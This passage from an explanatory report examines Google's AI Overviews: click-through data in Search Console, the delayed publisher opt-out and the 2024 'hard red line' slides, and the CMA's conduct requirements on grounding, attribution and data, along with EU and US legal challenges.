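The combined rate of 0.15% describes the average impression well, but not the average site. Leaving out one site raises the rate to 0.66%. Even that is lower than the CTR of many of the other nine, since five of the ten sites had a CTR of 1% or more, and three had more than 3.5%.

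Google counted sites, so a small blog counted for as much as a site with 153 million impressions. Two invented sites show how far apart the two methods can be:

| Invented sites | AI impressions | AI clicks | CTR in AI answers | CTR in Search overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reference site | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Small gardening site | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 2% |
| Both together | 100,100,000 | 103,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

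Half of these sites have a higher CTR in AI answers than in Search overall, as Google announced. Yet for the two together, a link in an AI answer is about 20 times less likely to attract a click. Schwartz didn't give each site's overall CTR, so his ten sites don't confirm Google's figure. But their CTRs vary enough that Google's figure and a very low combined CTR could both be right.

On 1 December, Search Engine Journal also reported on ten sites. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that their combined CTR in AI answers was less than half their combined CTR in web search. The two reports appeared within a day of each other and may rest on the same ten sites, so they may not be independent evidence. As in Schwartz's data, one very large site could also outweigh all the others in the combined rate.

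A higher CTR in AI answers doesn't always mean a site is doing well, either. Google's benchmark is each site's CTR in Search overall, which includes ordinary results that get fewer clicks because an Overview sits above them. If a site's overall CTR fell from 2% to 1% as Overviews spread, while its links in AI answers got 1.5%, it would be in Google's successful half despite having lost readers. Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a CTR of 0.7% in AI answers and 0.4% in Search overall. He called the overall rate "really bad".

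Schwartz also polled search specialists on X and LinkedIn. More of them reported a higher CTR in Search overall than in AI answers, but the gap wasn't large. This is close to Google's even split, though a poll of volunteers is weak evidence.

### Why the type of page matters

Southern (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, that AI answers had a lower CTR than regular results across whole sites. But when Southern compared the same pages, AI answers had a higher CTR for every type of page except homepages.

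Both findings can be true because the two kinds of link lead to different mixtures of pages. People who type a site's name into Google nearly always want its homepage, so they click the ordinary result for it very often. AI answers mostly deal with questions, and presumably link more often to articles and guides, which get fewer clicks wherever they appear. Here is how that could work for one invented site:

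| Invented site | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage, ordinary results | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Guides, ordinary results | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| **All ordinary results** | **100,000** | **4,900** | **4.9%** |
| Homepage, AI answers | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Guides, AI answers | 9,900 | 198 | 2% |
| **All AI answers** | **10,000** | **208** | **2.1%** |

On this site, links to guides have twice the click-through rate in AI answers that they have in ordinary results, but the site-wide rate in AI answers is less than half that in ordinary results. An owner who looked only at the site-wide rates would conclude that AI links were failing, and might be wrong about the pages that matter most.

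Southern's comparison is the most encouraging early result for Google, but it doesn't show that moving a link from the ordinary results into an AI answer would bring it more clicks. The same lawn-care guide can appear in the ordinary results for a vague search such as "lawn" and in an AI answer to a detailed question about killing clover without harming grass. The person asking the detailed question may be more likely to click wherever the link appears.

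News publishers' early results were less encouraging. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter on publishing strategy, checked a set of mostly publisher sites on the day the data appeared. Most had a lower CTR in AI answers than in Search overall. On the typical site in the set, AI answers supplied a noticeable minority of the clicks from web search. Wilson-Beales did not accuse Google of being wrong and warned that the sites weren't a fair sample of the web.

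Wilson-Beales also compared two periods and found that impressions in AI answers rose on every site between them, while CTR fell on most. So on most sites, clicks didn't grow as fast as impressions. They may still have risen. For example, if impressions grow from 10,000 to 15,000 and CTR falls from 1% to 0.8%, clicks rise from 100 to 120, rather than to the 150 that a steady CTR would bring. Publishers that track only impressions or only CTR would misjudge that gain.

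The gap was wider in Discover, the feed of suggested articles that Google shows on phones. AI features there accounted for a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests that the AI text may satisfy readers, or that Google may use it for stories that few people would have opened anyway.

On two sites, recent articles had a higher click-through rate than older ones, both in AI answers and in Search overall. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI answers are especially good at sending readers to fresh news. Comparing AI answers with ordinary results for similar pages avoids mistaking a general pattern for an effect of AI answers.

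Other site owners are now publishing their own figures. *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (Haynes, 2026), for example, analyses data from Haynes's own account. Such reports will accumulate slowly because Google hasn't made the AI data available through the API that other software uses to collect Search Console figures. Anyone who wants a large sample has to ask site owners to export their reports by hand, and the owners who agree may not be typical.

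### What Search Console can't show

The reports show a site owner that people clicked through from an AI answer, but not whether they used a hover pop-up, a carousel or a card at the bottom. Wilson-Beales raises a related problem with the Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that sometimes appears inside an Overview. Google's help pages don't specify whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, some publishers' healthy click rates may come from Top Stories, which existed before Overviews.

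Site owners also can't compare the same search with and without an AI answer. Google groups queries by topic instead of listing them, saying that many are unique and could reveal who made them. A gardening site might learn that it gets a 1% click-through rate on a group of queries about lawn weeds, but not whether the searchers wanted a quick fact or a full guide.

The breakdown by device could be more useful. The February pop-up worked only on desktop, so if it increased clicks, desktop CTR should have risen compared with phone CTR after 17 February. Nobody can check this in the AI reports, because their data start in May. If Google makes another desktop-only change, site owners could make that comparison, as long as nothing else changes on only one kind of device at the same time. They would need to compare clicks as well as rates, because the new design could also alter the number of impressions.

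The largest omission is the visits a site loses because of the Overview. In the earlier invented search, the gardening site got 8 visits from its link in the Overview but lost 42 overall. If Google showed Overviews for ten such searches instead of one, the site's clicks from AI answers would rise from 8 to 80, and its net loss would rise from 42 visits to 420. Search Console would record the tenfold increase in clicks, with no change in CTR.

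More visible links could reduce those losses, but eliminating them would take a very large increase in clicks. In the randomised experiment, which ended a week before the redesign, showing an Overview reduced clicks to websites by 0.25 per search, and links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. If that share also holds for the searches that produced an Overview, those links brought in about 0.03 clicks per search. To offset the loss, they would need to attract roughly nine times as many clicks without taking any from the ordinary results.

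## Why did Google call an opt-out a "huge engineering project"?

Publishers who doubted that better links would replace their lost visits wanted to leave AI answers but stay in ordinary search results. In February 2026 Google had no control that allowed this. Sulina Connal, who leads its news and books partnerships in Europe, called building one a "huge engineering project" because AI is integral to how search works. Some of the work was real, but it doesn't fully explain the wait. A Google executive's slides from April 2024 had listed such an opt-out and marked it as a "hard red line", and Google began testing one 16 weeks after Connal's speech.

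### What Connal said

Connal was speaking on 11 February at FT Strategies' News in the Digital Age conference in London. Two weeks earlier, the CMA had proposed making Google offer an opt-out. Google said the same day, in a blog post titled *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, that it was "exploring updates" of this kind. It added that any new control had to be simple for site owners and mustn't make Search "fragmented or confusing" for users.

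Tobitt quotes Connal as saying that Google had heard requests for more control "pretty consistently". She said adding the new controls was "a complex engineering, huge engineering project" because "AI is integral to how search works", but she didn't name a particular obstacle. Search Engine Roundtable interpreted the problem as how to block a site from AI features without disrupting Google's core search.

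Google uses AI models to interpret queries and assess pages for its ordinary results, as well as to write AI answers. It later argued to the CMA that a site that kept its content out of the ranking models could rank lower. An opt-out from AI answers alone wouldn't have to affect the ranking models, so the "integral" argument is weaker against that kind of opt-out.

### The controls publishers already had

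Site owners already had six main ways to limit what Google did with a page, using either instructions for crawlers in a file called robots.txt or tags in the page's code. The owner of the invented gardening site, for example, might want a page on clearing weeds from a lawn to keep its ordinary search result, with title and snippet, but not want Google to use the page in AI Overviews.

| Control | What it does | Ordinary result | AI Overviews |
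|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Stops Google's crawler from fetching the page | A bare link at best | Google can't read the text |
| noindex | Removes the page from Search | Gone | Gone |
| nosnippet | Bans extracts from the page | Title and link, but no snippet | The text stays out |
| max-snippet | Limits extracts to a set number of characters | A shorter snippet | Google can use less of the text |
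| data-nosnippet | Bans extracts from passages the owner marks | A snippet from the remaining text | Google can use the remaining text |
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Limits use of the page for Gemini outside Search | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Blocking Googlebot or adding noindex damages or removes a page's ordinary search result. The three snippet controls apply the same limit to the ordinary snippet and the AI Overview, so a site owner can't restrict one without restricting the other. Google-Extended doesn't affect the ordinary snippet or the AI Overview.

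The data-nosnippet attribute came closest to a solution. The owner could apply it to the instructions for killing weeds and leave the introduction available for the snippet. But an AI Overview could still use the introduction and link to the page, and the ordinary snippet could no longer show the passage that best answered the question.

Losing the snippet altogether can greatly reduce a site's traffic. Google reported in 2019 that news publishers lost 45% of their traffic in a test that showed only titles, web addresses and video thumbnails, according to *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025). Google was criticising legislation at the time, so it had a reason to stress the loss. If the same percentage applied to the gardening site, its 90 visits from the ordinary result would fall to about 50, and it would also lose the 8 visits from the Overview. An Overview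 written from other sites' pages would still appear above its result.

Google-Extended is a robots.txt instruction, not a separate crawler (PPC Land, 2026). Googlebot fetches the page as usual, and the instruction controls whether Google may also use it for Gemini. So Google could already treat the same page differently in different products, but didn't offer that choice within Search.

### What a separate control has to do

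Google has described what its opt-out toggle does, but not how it works inside Search. Its accounts of how it produces AI answers suggest that the control has to do roughly the following for the lawn page:

1. Let Googlebot keep fetching the page, because the ordinary results still need it.
2. Attach the owner's choice to the page in Google's index. The owner sets the toggle in Search Console, so Google has to match each page, including new ones, to the right setting.
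3. Leave the page out when retrieving material for an AI answer, both for the user's question and for every extra search the model runs, without moving it in the ordinary results.
4. Keep its text out of the model's input, and replace any stored answers that already used it.
5. Keep it out of the links, which Google adds last. A page that retrieval left out could otherwise return as support for a sentence based on another site.

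These steps are inference, but Google has confirmed several of the results. Excluded pages can't help ground AI answers or appear as links in them, and Google doesn't use opting out as a ranking signal elsewhere. Google also says some content takes longer to disappear partly because of caching, which fits the need to replace stored material.

None of these checks looks especially difficult on its own. Most of the effort presumably goes into applying them everywhere a page can enter an answer, and testing that they don't slow Search down or change the ordinary results. That could be a large job at Google's scale.

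But Google already had a way to carry a site owner's choice from a page to an AI answer, because the nosnippet tag kept a page's text out of AI Overviews. It lacked a tag that did this without also removing the ordinary search snippet. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association made a similar argument for page-level controls, saying Google could add a tag like those it already supported.

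Google replied that page-level controls would require it to crawl pages constantly, which would burden both it and publishers. A tag takes effect only after Google next crawls the page, but that is also true of the nosnippet tag. The CMA had seen no evidence that the new controls would require more crawling.

Training poses a harder problem. Google can leave a page out of the next answer, but it told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove content its models had already been trained on. Some of those models also help with ranking. Neither difficulty prevents Google from excluding a page from grounding, because the same model can write an answer from other pages.

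### The "hard red line" of 2024

The sceptical explanation for the delay is that Google could have offered an opt-out earlier but preferred not to. The main evidence is a set of slides by Chetna Bindra, a product management executive at Google Search, from April 2024, the month before AI Overviews launched in the US. The slides became public in May 2025, during hearings on remedies in the US antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Tobitt reported on them on 12 May, and Bloomberg did so a week later.

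Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) sets out the options on one slide, which used AI Overviews' earlier name, Search Generative Experience (SGE):

| Option | What publishers could have done |
|---|---|
| 1. No new controls | Limit how Google displayed their content, or leave its index |
| 2. No new controls, but a new public explanation of nosnippet | Use nosnippet to limit grounding as well as display |
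| 3. Control over parts of a page | Keep chosen sections out of indexing, training and display |
| 4. Control over display | Leave features that answer questions directly, but keep snippets and ranking |
| 5. Separate display in SGE from display in ordinary results | Keep content out of SGE, though Google could still train on it |
| 6. Separate grounding from training | Keep content out of the material Google retrieves for AI answers |

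Tobitt (2025) reports that option 6 was the "hard red line" and option 2 was the recommended choice. Tobitt applies the label "likely unstable" to option 1, whereas Search Engine Roundtable thought it belonged to option 2. Tobitt's version seems more plausible, because Bindra is unlikely to have recommended an option marked as unstable.

The slides advised Google to "silently update" its position, with "no public announcement". They also advised against telling publishers that nosnippet opted them out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation". Tobitt presents this as Google's reason for refusing the grounding opt-out, but the quoted passage gives it only as a reason to avoid making that statement about nosnippet. The passage shows that Google was thinking about the commercial value of grounding, but doesn't prove that money was why it refused the opt-out.

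Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reports that the document also gives a technical reason, which is that offering publishers a choice would make training AI models in Search too complicated. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, made a related argument in court on 6 May 2025. NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, which carries Bloomberg's full report, quotes her as saying that separate opt-outs for each AI feature would mean "every single feature on the page needs a different model". Running them all would require more chips and make fast responses harder.

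Reid was answering questions about a US Department of Justice proposal that included opt-outs from training for each model. Her argument makes sense for those opt-outs, because a model can't have learned from a newspaper for one feature but not for another. The argument is much weaker against a grounding opt-out, which changes the pages a model receives and doesn't require a new model.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the document was an early list of options that "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions". If so, the document is also poor evidence that an opt-out was technically impossible. Google's next steps closely matched the recommendation. It launched AI Overviews with no separate opt-out, and in November 2024 it advised publishers who wanted to stay out of them to use nosnippet and data-nosnippet.

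The slides point to both a policy choice and a technical obstacle, but the policy choice better explains why publishers couldn't opt out of grounding. The obstacles Google described mostly concerned training, which the toggle it later built doesn't affect. Much like options 5 and 6 together, the toggle keeps a site from being shown in AI answers or used to ground them. This doesn't show how quickly Google could have built it in 2024, but planning for an opt-out before the US launch would probably have been easier than adding one to a product with billions of users.

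### From "exploring" to a worldwide release

On 25 February 2026, two weeks after Connal's speech, Google told the CMA that a control over grounding was "achievable". By 18 March it was "developing further updates" to let sites opt out. On 3 June, Google announced a test with some UK site owners in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The CMA made such controls compulsory the same day and set most of its deadlines for December.

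Google started acting on site owners' choices on 17 June, at first only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. The setting began appearing in accounts elsewhere in July. Jamie Indigo, a search specialist at the US company Cox Automotive, reported seeing it. On 31 August Schwartz reported that everyone should soon have it, and the next day that Google had released it worldwide "for real this time" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*).

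The UK test began 16 weeks after Connal's speech, and the worldwide release came less than seven months after the speech. That is fast for a project Google called huge, but the dates don't show how big it was, because Google can put many engineers on a problem and some of the work may have started before January.

Google's position on training also changed. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in court that Google's search division could train on content from publishers who had opted out of AI training. In February 2026 Google told the CMA that a training control for AI features in Search was "unworkable". By June it had accepted that a narrower control was feasible. If a site used Google-Extended, Google could stop using its content to fine-tune (further train) models that only write AI answers in Search. The narrower control didn't cover models that also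 help with ranking, and covering those had been Google's main objection.

### What the toggle covers

The toggle applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together, so a site can't leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the toggle, describes three settings: include the site, exclude it, or follow the setting of a larger part of the site. Sites are included unless the owner changes this.

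An excluded site gets no links, impressions or visits from these features, and Google can't use its pages to write answers in them. The toggle leaves several other uses alone:

| What a site owner wants to stop | Control to use |
|---|---|
| Links and grounding in Search's AI features | Opt-out toggle |
| Training of Gemini models, including those that write AI answers in Search | Google-Extended |
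| Grounding in the Gemini app | Google-Extended |
| Appearing in Google Search at all | noindex |

Google can still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for example by learning how people use language. The toggle also doesn't override a shop's choices in Google Ads or in Merchant Center, where shops list products. And it doesn't stop AI answers from using similar material on other sites, so if the newspaper that broke a story opts out, Google can still write an answer from other outlets' rewrites.

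The effect on Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews is less clear, because Top Stories is also an ordinary search feature. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, tracked US search results for trending news. Of the results with a Top Stories box, 15.5% had it inside an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, expects the toggle to remove publishers from these boxes. Google's help page doesn't cover them, and Google hadn't confirmed Shehata's view when the article appeared in August.

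An owner can register a whole site or a section of it as a "property" in Search Console and give each property its own setting. The gardening site could exclude its whole domain and then include its folder of plant reviews. Each page follows the smallest property that contains it and has its own setting, so a new review would be included automatically. An owner can also miss pages by mistake. For example, if they register only the version of the address that starts with "www", the setting doesn't cover the version without it. *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google said in October 2026 it would notify the owner of a whole domain when a smaller property overrides the domain's setting.

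A change generally takes a few days to work. Google's help page says content stops appearing within one to two days after the control goes live, though caching may delay some of it.

Google plans to support another control in 2027, for AI training. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a single robots.txt instruction that would apply across participating AI companies. Google would treat it like a block on Google-Extended, unless the site had set Google-Extended separately. The instruction wouldn't remove a site from AI Overviews or AI Mode, so owners would still need the toggle for that.

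Owners also can't yet easily use the toggle for individual pages. Google told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible but would take nine months, and warned that the work could be damaging if the industry later settled on a different standard. The controls are due by 3 March 2027. Until then, the gardening site's owner can exclude the folder of lawn advice, but has no simple tag to exclude only the weed page.

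## What have regulators and courts required of Google?

The UK has gone further than the EU or the US. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers without being penalised in ordinary results, to credit its sources clearly, and to give publishers data on how people use their links. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December. The European Commission opened an investigation into similar complaints in December 2025. In the US, publishers have sued Google, but their cases had reportedly stalled by October 2026.

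### How the CMA gained the power to set rules

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a firm as having strategic market status in a digital activity. Broadly, such a firm has lasting market power, and many others depend on it. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that activity. Unlike in an ordinary competition case, it doesn't have to prove that the firm broke the law, but each rule must be proportionate and promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

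The CMA began investigating Google's search services on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not Google's Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

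Google's senior director for competition, Bethell (2025), responded the same day in *The CMA's designation of Google Search*. He wrote that British users often got new features months before other Europeans and that Search had contributed £118 billion to the UK economy in 2023. Neither point addresses the publishers' complaint about how Google shares that value with the sites it relies on.

### From the January proposals to the June order

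On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed rules in four areas: publishers' content, fair ranking, users' choice of search engine, and data portability. On content, it was concerned that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their pages, too little information about that use, and too little credit for it. It put off the question of payment, planning to wait 12 months before deciding whether to work on fair terms.

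The consultation was still open when Google changed its links on 17 February. The CMA published the responses on 18 March, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. It then changed its proposal in several ways:

| Issue | January proposal | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models that write AI answers | No control required | Publishers can withhold their content, but Google needn't remove what it has already used |
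| Opting out single pages | Mentioned in the CMA's guidance | Part of the binding text |
| Crediting sources | "Sufficient" attribution | Clear and accurate attribution, with a clear way to reach the source |
| Accuracy of AI answers | Google would publish measurements | Google must explain how it checks and measures accuracy |
| Retaliation outside the UK | No specific rule | Google mustn't penalise publishers for opting out |

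Of the CMA's changes, publishers gained most from the added control over training. Many had warned that if they opted out of grounding, Google could use their articles to fine-tune its models instead, and the CMA agreed that this was a risk.

Google gained most on accuracy, where the CMA dropped the requirement to publish measurements. Without similar figures from other companies, people would have had nothing to compare Google's with. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of similar services. This is reasonable, but outsiders still depend on studies such as the one by Xu and colleagues to find out how often the cited pages support an AI Overview.

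The CMA also rejected crawler separation, a remedy that many publishers preferred. Google would have used one crawler for ordinary search and another for AI, so that a site could block the AI crawler and still allow the search one. The BBC, DMG Media and the internet company Cloudflare were among those that thought this would be more effective than a control run by Google. Publishers could have seen for themselves which crawler visited, how often, and what it collected.

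Google called crawler separation an "extreme structural remedy" that could double the load on sites that wanted to appear in AI answers. The CMA decided that separation and the control would be about equally effective, because even with separate crawlers someone would have to check that Google wasn't passing pages from one system to the other. It chose the control because it expected this option to cost much less. Some publishers pointed out that Google already ran several crawlers, but the CMA replied that most of them were small. According to figures the CMA cites, Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3%.

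### What the order requires

The binding text is only about a page and a half long. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets these duties:

| Subject | What Google must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | Let publishers withhold folders of pages from grounding | 3 December 2026 |
| AI answers, single pages | Let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding | 3 March 2027 |
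| Training and other AI products | Let publishers withhold content from AI training, and from grounding in products such as the Gemini assistant | 3 December 2026 |
| Workarounds | Not try to get around a publisher's choice by acquiring the content elsewhere | 3 December 2026 |
| Ranking | Not demote or otherwise penalise publishers for opting out | 3 December 2026 |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them | 3 December 2026 |
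| Data | Give publishers clear and detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers | 3 December 2026 |
| Explanations | Publish how it uses content, what the controls do, how it credits sources, and how it checks facts | 3 December 2026 |

The CMA issued the notice on 3 June, giving Google nine months to implement the page-level control and six months for everything else. Some reports, including Sky News' *Google search given nine months to implement UK 'conduct requirement'* (2026), applied the nine-month period to the whole order. The order runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

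Under the order, a publisher is anyone who makes content available on the web, so the invented gardening site has the same rights as a national newspaper. Most of the duties apply only when the reader is in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. They cover an Ohio site whose pages feed an AI answer shown to someone in Leeds, but not a London newspaper when the reader is in New York. Google went beyond what was required by releasing the opt-out toggle worldwide.

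The ban on retaliation has no such limit. The CMA added it partly because publishers might fear that Google would respond to an opt-out in the UK by demoting them in other countries.

That ban depends on Google's purpose. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain that Google mustn't use ranking signals designed to demote sites that opt out, or remove their snippets. But the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on its rankings. Suppose the gardening site opts out and falls from second place to fifth. Google has broken the rule if it demoted the site for opting out, but probably not if the fall was a side effect, and the site's owner can't tell which it was.

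For this reason, Guardian Media Group asked for continuous checks by an outside auditor. The CMA decided to rely at first on its power to demand evidence and on Google's own reports, although it can still commission an independent expert if it has concerns.

The rule against workarounds also has an exception. Google must not knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that include the site's content if that content was obtained legally. The Financial Times, DMG Media and others objected that the legality of some datasets is disputed. The exception probably matters more for training than for grounding, because old pages are of little use for answering questions about current news.

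Google may also negotiate with publishers over whether they use the controls. In July, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that new deals with Google prevented publishers from opting out. The CMA's notes suggest such a deal isn't in itself a breach, presumably because the publisher has agreed to stay in return for something.

The CMA expects Google to provide impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI answers, separately from ordinary results. Many publishers also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people increasingly move between the two within one search, and that separate figures would be volatile. In a summary published in August, the CMA confirmed that Google is allowed to combine the two sets. A newspaper whose links do well in AI Overviews but badly in AI Mode may therefore see only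 the combined figures.

Google must also give publishers an easy way to identify visits that come from AI answers. Publishers could then use their own software to see how long those visitors stay and whether they subscribe, and so check Google's claim that AI answers send higher-quality visitors. Google had argued that publishers could already judge this with existing tools. The CMA disagreed. It asked for labelled visits instead of a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

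A second order, on fair ranking, followed on 17 June. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria and also covers AI answers, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). In its response to the consultation, Google said the CMA had found no evidence of unfair ranking and was acting only on some publishers' lack of trust.

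### Google's arguments against the rules

The CMA said it made the publisher order to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google and to let readers check where an answer came from. It was also concerned that Google could use content it had collected for search to get ahead of rival AI companies.

By its February response, Google supported a control over grounding, but it disputed much of the reasoning. It argued that publishers were losing traffic because of changes that began long before AI answers, such as the move to social media and podcasts. It cited a 2016 European Commission survey in which 47% of UK users who read news through search engines, social media and news aggregators didn't click through to the articles. Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the UK until September 2024.

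The survey shows that many people already read headlines without opening the articles, but not whether AI answers have since made more people do so. The randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which appeared two months after Google's response, is much better evidence on that question. It found that AI Overviews reduce clicks, at least among US desktop users.

Google also criticised the CMA's evidence on how much publishers depend on it. The CMA had estimated that Google supplied 37% of news publishers' online referrals, and Google said this figure was based on only 13 publishers and was too high. The CMA didn't gather more data for its final decision, reasoning that the benefits it had left out of its calculation were larger than any overestimate. Google's criticism weakens the CMA's estimate of the order's benefits, which the CMA itself says are hard to quantify precisely. It is a weaker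 argument against the control itself, because a control that costs little can be worthwhile even if its benefits are modest.

The CMA cited Google's announcement that it was developing an opt-out as a sign that building one wouldn't be too burdensome. Sulina Connal called it a "huge engineering project", but the cost seems manageable for Google.

Google also objected that the rules bind it and not its competitors. It pointed out that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, and warned that Google might have to reveal how its systems work while rivals kept theirs secret. The CMA responded by letting Google withhold commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests. Google has to tell the CMA what it has left out and why, and it can't withhold information merely because publishers might opt out if they knew it.

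There is also a reason to treat Google differently. Before the toggle, a publisher that kept its text out of Google's AI answers could lose much of its search traffic, whereas blocking OpenAI's training crawler doesn't reduce a publisher's visitors from Google.

One of Google's objections was that separate controls for grounding and training could let publishers free-ride. They might let Google use their pages in answers, which can bring visits, but refuse to help train the models that produce those answers. Google made this argument about its products outside Search, where the CMA kept a single control for both uses.

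Within Search, publishers can now do something close to what Google feared. The gardening site can stay in AI Overviews by leaving the toggle alone, and use Google-Extended to keep its pages out of future training. Using Google-Extended would also stop the Gemini assistant from grounding its answers in those pages. It is debatable whether this is free-riding, since the site would still supply the material for the answers that link to it.

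Some publishers also thought the order too weak because it did not require Google to ask permission before using their work in AI, as they believe copyright law does. The CMA left that question to the UK government, which is working separately on AI and copyright.

### Compliance so far

Google released much of what the order requires shortly before the deadline. The toggle had been available worldwide since September, and site owners could already apply it to folders. Google published its document on attribution and factuality nine days before the duties took effect, and added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console two days before the deadline.

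These releases closely match what the CMA had asked for. In its June notes, the CMA said Google should explain how it identifies the pages to credit, how publishers can report mistakes, and what it does about factual errors. It also specified two figures, clicks and click-through rates, four months before Google told Schwartz in October that it was still working out which figures would help website owners most. Google may have planned some of this work anyway, but it had a legal duty to finish it by 3 December.

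None of this establishes that Google complies fully. Search Console's totals show a publisher how many clicks came from AI answers but not which visitors made them, so the totals alone don't provide the labelled visits that the CMA expects. The page-level control isn't due until March. The rules on ranking and workarounds concern Google's internal operations, which publishers can't see.

The CMA expected Google to submit an implementation plan within a month of the order. Google must then report every six months for the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. The reports must include how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects Google to publish a summary. If the CMA finds a breach, it can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

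The CMA will monitor whether the order works as well as whether Google obeys it. It plans to look at how publishers use the controls, what happens to their traffic, and whether Google makes more deals to pay for content. In July its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the CMA would "stand ready" to work on payment if the order didn't secure a fair exchange.

### Would the February redesign have met the attribution duty?

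The redesign would probably have met part of the duty, mainly on desktop, but the duty did not take effect until more than nine months later.

| Part of the duty | What the February redesign contributed |
|---|---|
| Clear attribution | More noticeable icons on all devices and, on desktop, site names and headlines in a pop-up |
| Accurate attribution | Little, because the design of a link doesn't determine whether it leads to the right page |
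| A clear way to reach the source | On desktop, a card beside the statement that opens the site with one click |
| A published explanation | Nothing |

The weakest point is accuracy. In February, one publisher reported a mistaken summary of a product review to the CMA, and a larger icon would not have corrected the mistake.

The order requires Google to take only "reasonable steps" on clarity, and lets it consider users' experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The CMA said that people can legitimately disagree about the best design and that it didn't want to prescribe one. A pop-up that hides the names of sites until the pointer moves could therefore be acceptable, though it might not have been if the order had required "prominent" attribution, as the trade bodies wanted.

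To judge whether the attribution duty is working, the CMA may count the links in AI answers or study how far users trust them. A redesign that added links would do well on the first measure even if nobody clicked them. The CMA also intends to examine clicks and referrals, but to judge whether the order as a whole helps publishers keep their traffic.

Google announced the redesign 20 days after the consultation on the CMA's proposals opened. Eight days later, it cited its prominent link icons to the CMA as a reason not to regulate attribution. This connects the redesign to Google's argument against regulation, but neither the argument nor the timing shows whether the proposals caused the redesign.

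Search specialists saw Google testing the hover design on 27 November 2025, two months before the CMA published its proposals, so the proposals can't have been the original reason for it. General pressure from regulators could still have played a part, and could have affected the launch date, because the CMA had published a list of possible measures for Google's search services in June 2025 and designated Google that October. But Stein's announcement didn't mention the CMA, and the CMA's final decision discusses the changes Google announced in May 2026 but doesn't mention those of February. Google also had an obvious commercial reason to improve its links, since publishers had been complaining about them for more than a year.

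### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google had broken EU competition rules by using other people's content for AI. According to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the UK order, the Commission was concerned that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission is also examining whether publishers should have been paid, and how Google uses creators' YouTube videos to train its models. Google said at the time that the case risked holding back innovation in a very competitive market.

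The Commission has to prove that Google holds a dominant position and has abused it, whereas the CMA could set rules for the future once it had designated Google. Proving abuse usually takes years, and the Commission has no legal deadline. If it succeeds, it can fine Google and order it to change its conduct.

The case was still open in June 2026, when the CMA listed it among the foreign developments it would follow. Google's toggle has since removed part of the Commission's original concern, because publishers in the EU can use it too. The toggle doesn't settle whether Google owed those publishers anything for the years before they could use it, and it doesn't cover training on YouTube videos.

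### Lawsuits in the United States

No US regulator has powers like the CMA's over Google's search engine, so American publishers have gone to court. The main suits rely on competition law.

Chegg, which sells online homework help, sued Google in federal court in Washington in February 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued in the same court that September. Both accuse Google of reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful firm supplies one thing only to those who give it another. They say Google sends search traffic only to sites that also let it use their content in AI answers. Both also accuse Google of unjust enrichment, meaning that it profited from their work without paying for it.

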